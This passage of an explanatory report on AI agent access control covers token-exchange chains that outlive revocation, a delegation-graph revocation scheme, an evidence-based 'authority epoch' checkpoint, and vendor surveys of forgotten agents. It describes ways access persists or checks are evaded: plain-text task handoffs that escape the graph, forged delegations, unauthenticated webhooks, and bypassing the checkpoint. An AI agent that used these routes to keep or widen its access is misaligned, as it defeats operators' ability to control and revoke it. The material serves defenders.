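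Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent may also keep working after its parent changes plan. Token exchange, which agents use to pass on limited rights, does not tie the new token's lifetime to later changes in the old one. The standard lets servers pass revocations along the chain but does not require them to.

Suppose Maya's assistant has a five-minute token that expires at 10:05, and at 10:01 her company stops renewing its access. At 10:04 the assistant exchanges the token for one that lets the invoice agent work until 10:09. At 10:08 the invoice agent does the same for a third agent, whose token lasts until 10:13. Access therefore continues for twelve minutes after the company decided to end it. The authorization server can prevent this by checking at each exchange whether Maya's grant still exists. It can also make each new token expire no later than the one it came from, so that all access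 ends by 10:05.

Withdrawing a permission may not stop an action that is already in a queue. If Maya's assistant schedules an email for the evening and the company then withdraws the assistant's permission to send email, the mail system may still send the message, because it checked that permission when it accepted the message.

Finally, revocation does not bring back data. A cached copy remains readable after access to its source is revoked, and so does a file on an attacker's disk. Theft from a vault is especially bad because the vault holds credentials for other systems. The company has to replace each credential in the system that accepts it, and each one remains exposed until then.

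### Revocation over a graph of delegations

Several people may share an agent, which makes it hard to decide how much access to withdraw. Suppose the invoice agent works for Maya through her assistant and for Tom in finance through another agent. If only the assistant's token is cancelled, the invoice agent may keep working on Maya's task, but shutting down the invoice agent would interrupt Tom's work.

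VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang survey, represents delegations as a graph of people and agents, with an edge from whoever grants rights to whoever receives them. Revoking a delegation removes its edge, but an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of valid delegations still leads to it.

| Delegation | Before revocation | After the company removes Maya's grant to her assistant |
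|---|---|---|
| Maya → her assistant | valid | removed |
| Her assistant → invoice agent | valid | no valid path from Maya |
| Tom → finance agent | valid | valid |
| Finance agent → invoice agent | valid | valid |

The assistant no longer has a path from any person, so it loses its access. The invoice agent keeps working because its path from Tom is intact. For this to be safe, the agent must also lose the rights that came only from Maya. For example, if Tom may read invoices but only Maya had allowed the agent to read supplier contracts, the agent should no longer be able to read the contracts.

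The rule depends on a complete graph. Agents can also pass on work in plain text, and the recipient may carry out the request under its own credentials. The first agent then gets the result without any transfer of permissions, so the graph has no edge to remove. An intruder could also exploit the rule by creating a second delegation that looks legitimate, which would preserve the access after the company removed the original one.

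### Tying authority to current evidence

Revocation usually begins when someone decides to withdraw a permission. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, instead proposes making an agent's permissions depend continuously on the evidence that justified them. Under this scheme, called ACCA, a company sets a limit on what an agent may do and records which tests, approvals or monitoring results support each level of authority.

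The system distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the present situation. Shajari's main example is a trading agent that a firm tested in calm markets. The test report may still be genuine and up to date when prices become volatile, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone.

1. It notices a relevant change, such as a market disruption, a new model or a failed security control.
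2. It identifies the evidence that depended on the old conditions and decides which claims about the agent still have support.
3. It applies the firm's policy to those claims. The result might be a lower trading limit, a requirement for human approval, or permission only to make recommendations.
4. If the agent's authority has changed, the system raises a version number, which Shajari calls the authority epoch.

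The version number, or epoch, prevents queued actions from running under outdated permissions. Suppose the system approves an order under epoch 41 and queues it, and then the trading limit falls and the epoch becomes 42. When a worker program tries to submit the order, the checkpoint in front of the broker compares the numbers and refuses it. The order then needs a full new authorization under the lower limit. If a change doesn't affect the agent's authority, the epoch stays the same, so the change doesn't force waiting orders to be reauthorized.

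An agent's authority can also rise again when new evidence supports it, but never above the ceiling. A change to the agent can be treated like a market disruption. An agent that has rewritten its own instructions or received a new model should not keep its rights just because its identity is the same.

The evidence for ACCA is limited so far. Shajari ran scripted scenarios with a simulated broker and claims only that the implementation behaved as intended in that one field. He presents his work as an addition to older access systems, which already recheck permissions during use. Like a credential broker, the checkpoint works only if the agent cannot bypass it.

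ACCA also can't react to a change that nobody has measured. In the five-minute attack, the sign-in with the stolen secret would have looked like the application's own. ACCA would have reduced the application's authority only after another control had flagged the sign-in as suspicious, so it shortens C and R more than D.

### Agents that nobody uses

Many idle agents keep their access. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports a 12-week study by the vendor Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' production systems. About 76% of enabled agents had no recorded run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had none in the previous 180.

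The 44% figure is the better measure of neglect. An agent that prepares a quarterly report is idle for about 90 days between runs, so the shorter test can count it as dormant even though someone needs it. Even the longer test would count an agent that runs once a year as dormant. The sample is drawn from a security vendor's customers, which may be more or less neglectful than other companies.

About a quarter of the dormant agents had a webhook that anyone could use from outside the company. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when it receives a request. These webhooks did not check who sent the request, so an attacker who knows the address can start the agent without stealing a credential. The agent then runs with the access its owner once gave it.

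Of all the agents in the study, 19% had non-expiring API keys or tokens in their configuration. R has no upper limit for these credentials, because they work until someone cancels them at the service that issued them, and someone who has forgotten the agent is unlikely to do that.

A second vendor's figures appear in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, an interview with Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security. He says that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used since their creation, although their credentials still worked, and that 51% of the chatbots' actions in outside services used credentials written into the configuration instead of OAuth. He gives no sample size or method, so the figures support little more than the general point that unused access is common. They are not comparable with the figures from Arrakis, which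 cover a broader group of agents and measure recent runs. Both companies also profit from the concern that such figures cause.

### An inventory with named owners

Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says leftover access persists because in most companies nobody is responsible for removing agents that are no longer in use. Apelblat gives a similar reason, saying that business users often create agents themselves, outside the normal access reviews, and that the credentials are hidden in the settings behind a chat window.

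An inventory would list each agent with its owner, its credentials, the services it can reach, the programs that depend on it and the date of its last run. It would shorten the exposure time mainly by reducing C. GitGuardian advises finding out which applications use a stolen key before replacing it, because they may stop working when the key is cut off. A team that already has this information can act at once instead of choosing between leaving the thief with access for longer and causing an outage of unknown size. In Maya's company, the entry for the invoice agent would show that Tom's department also uses it before anyone shut the agent down.

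The inventory could also help detect unintended activity, because it lists each agent's owner and the date of its last run. If an agent that has not run for seven months starts reading customer records, its owner can say whether that was intended. Without this information, the same activity looks like ordinary automation.

The largest gain would come from removing access before anyone steals it. If the Arrakis figure held for a company with 1,000 enabled agents, 440 would have been idle for at least 180 days. The company could suspend these and ask their owners which ones they need. Suspension is safer than deletion because, if an agent prepares a yearly tax report, its owner can have it switched on again. The company should then cancel the other idle agents' credentials at the services that issued them.

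Such a list goes out of date quickly if people have to fill it in by hand. Apelblat suggests treating the set-up of an agent as identity management from the start. A company could, for example, refuse to issue a credential until someone has registered as the agent's owner, and make every grant expire unless the owner renews it. When the owner leaves, the company would transfer the agent to a colleague or suspend it along with the owner's account.

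This does not cover keys that employees obtain directly from outside services. An owner with two hundred agents may also extend every grant without looking. The company can limit this by showing the last run next to each request and by not offering to extend unused grants. An owner who needs an unused grant would then have to ask for it again.
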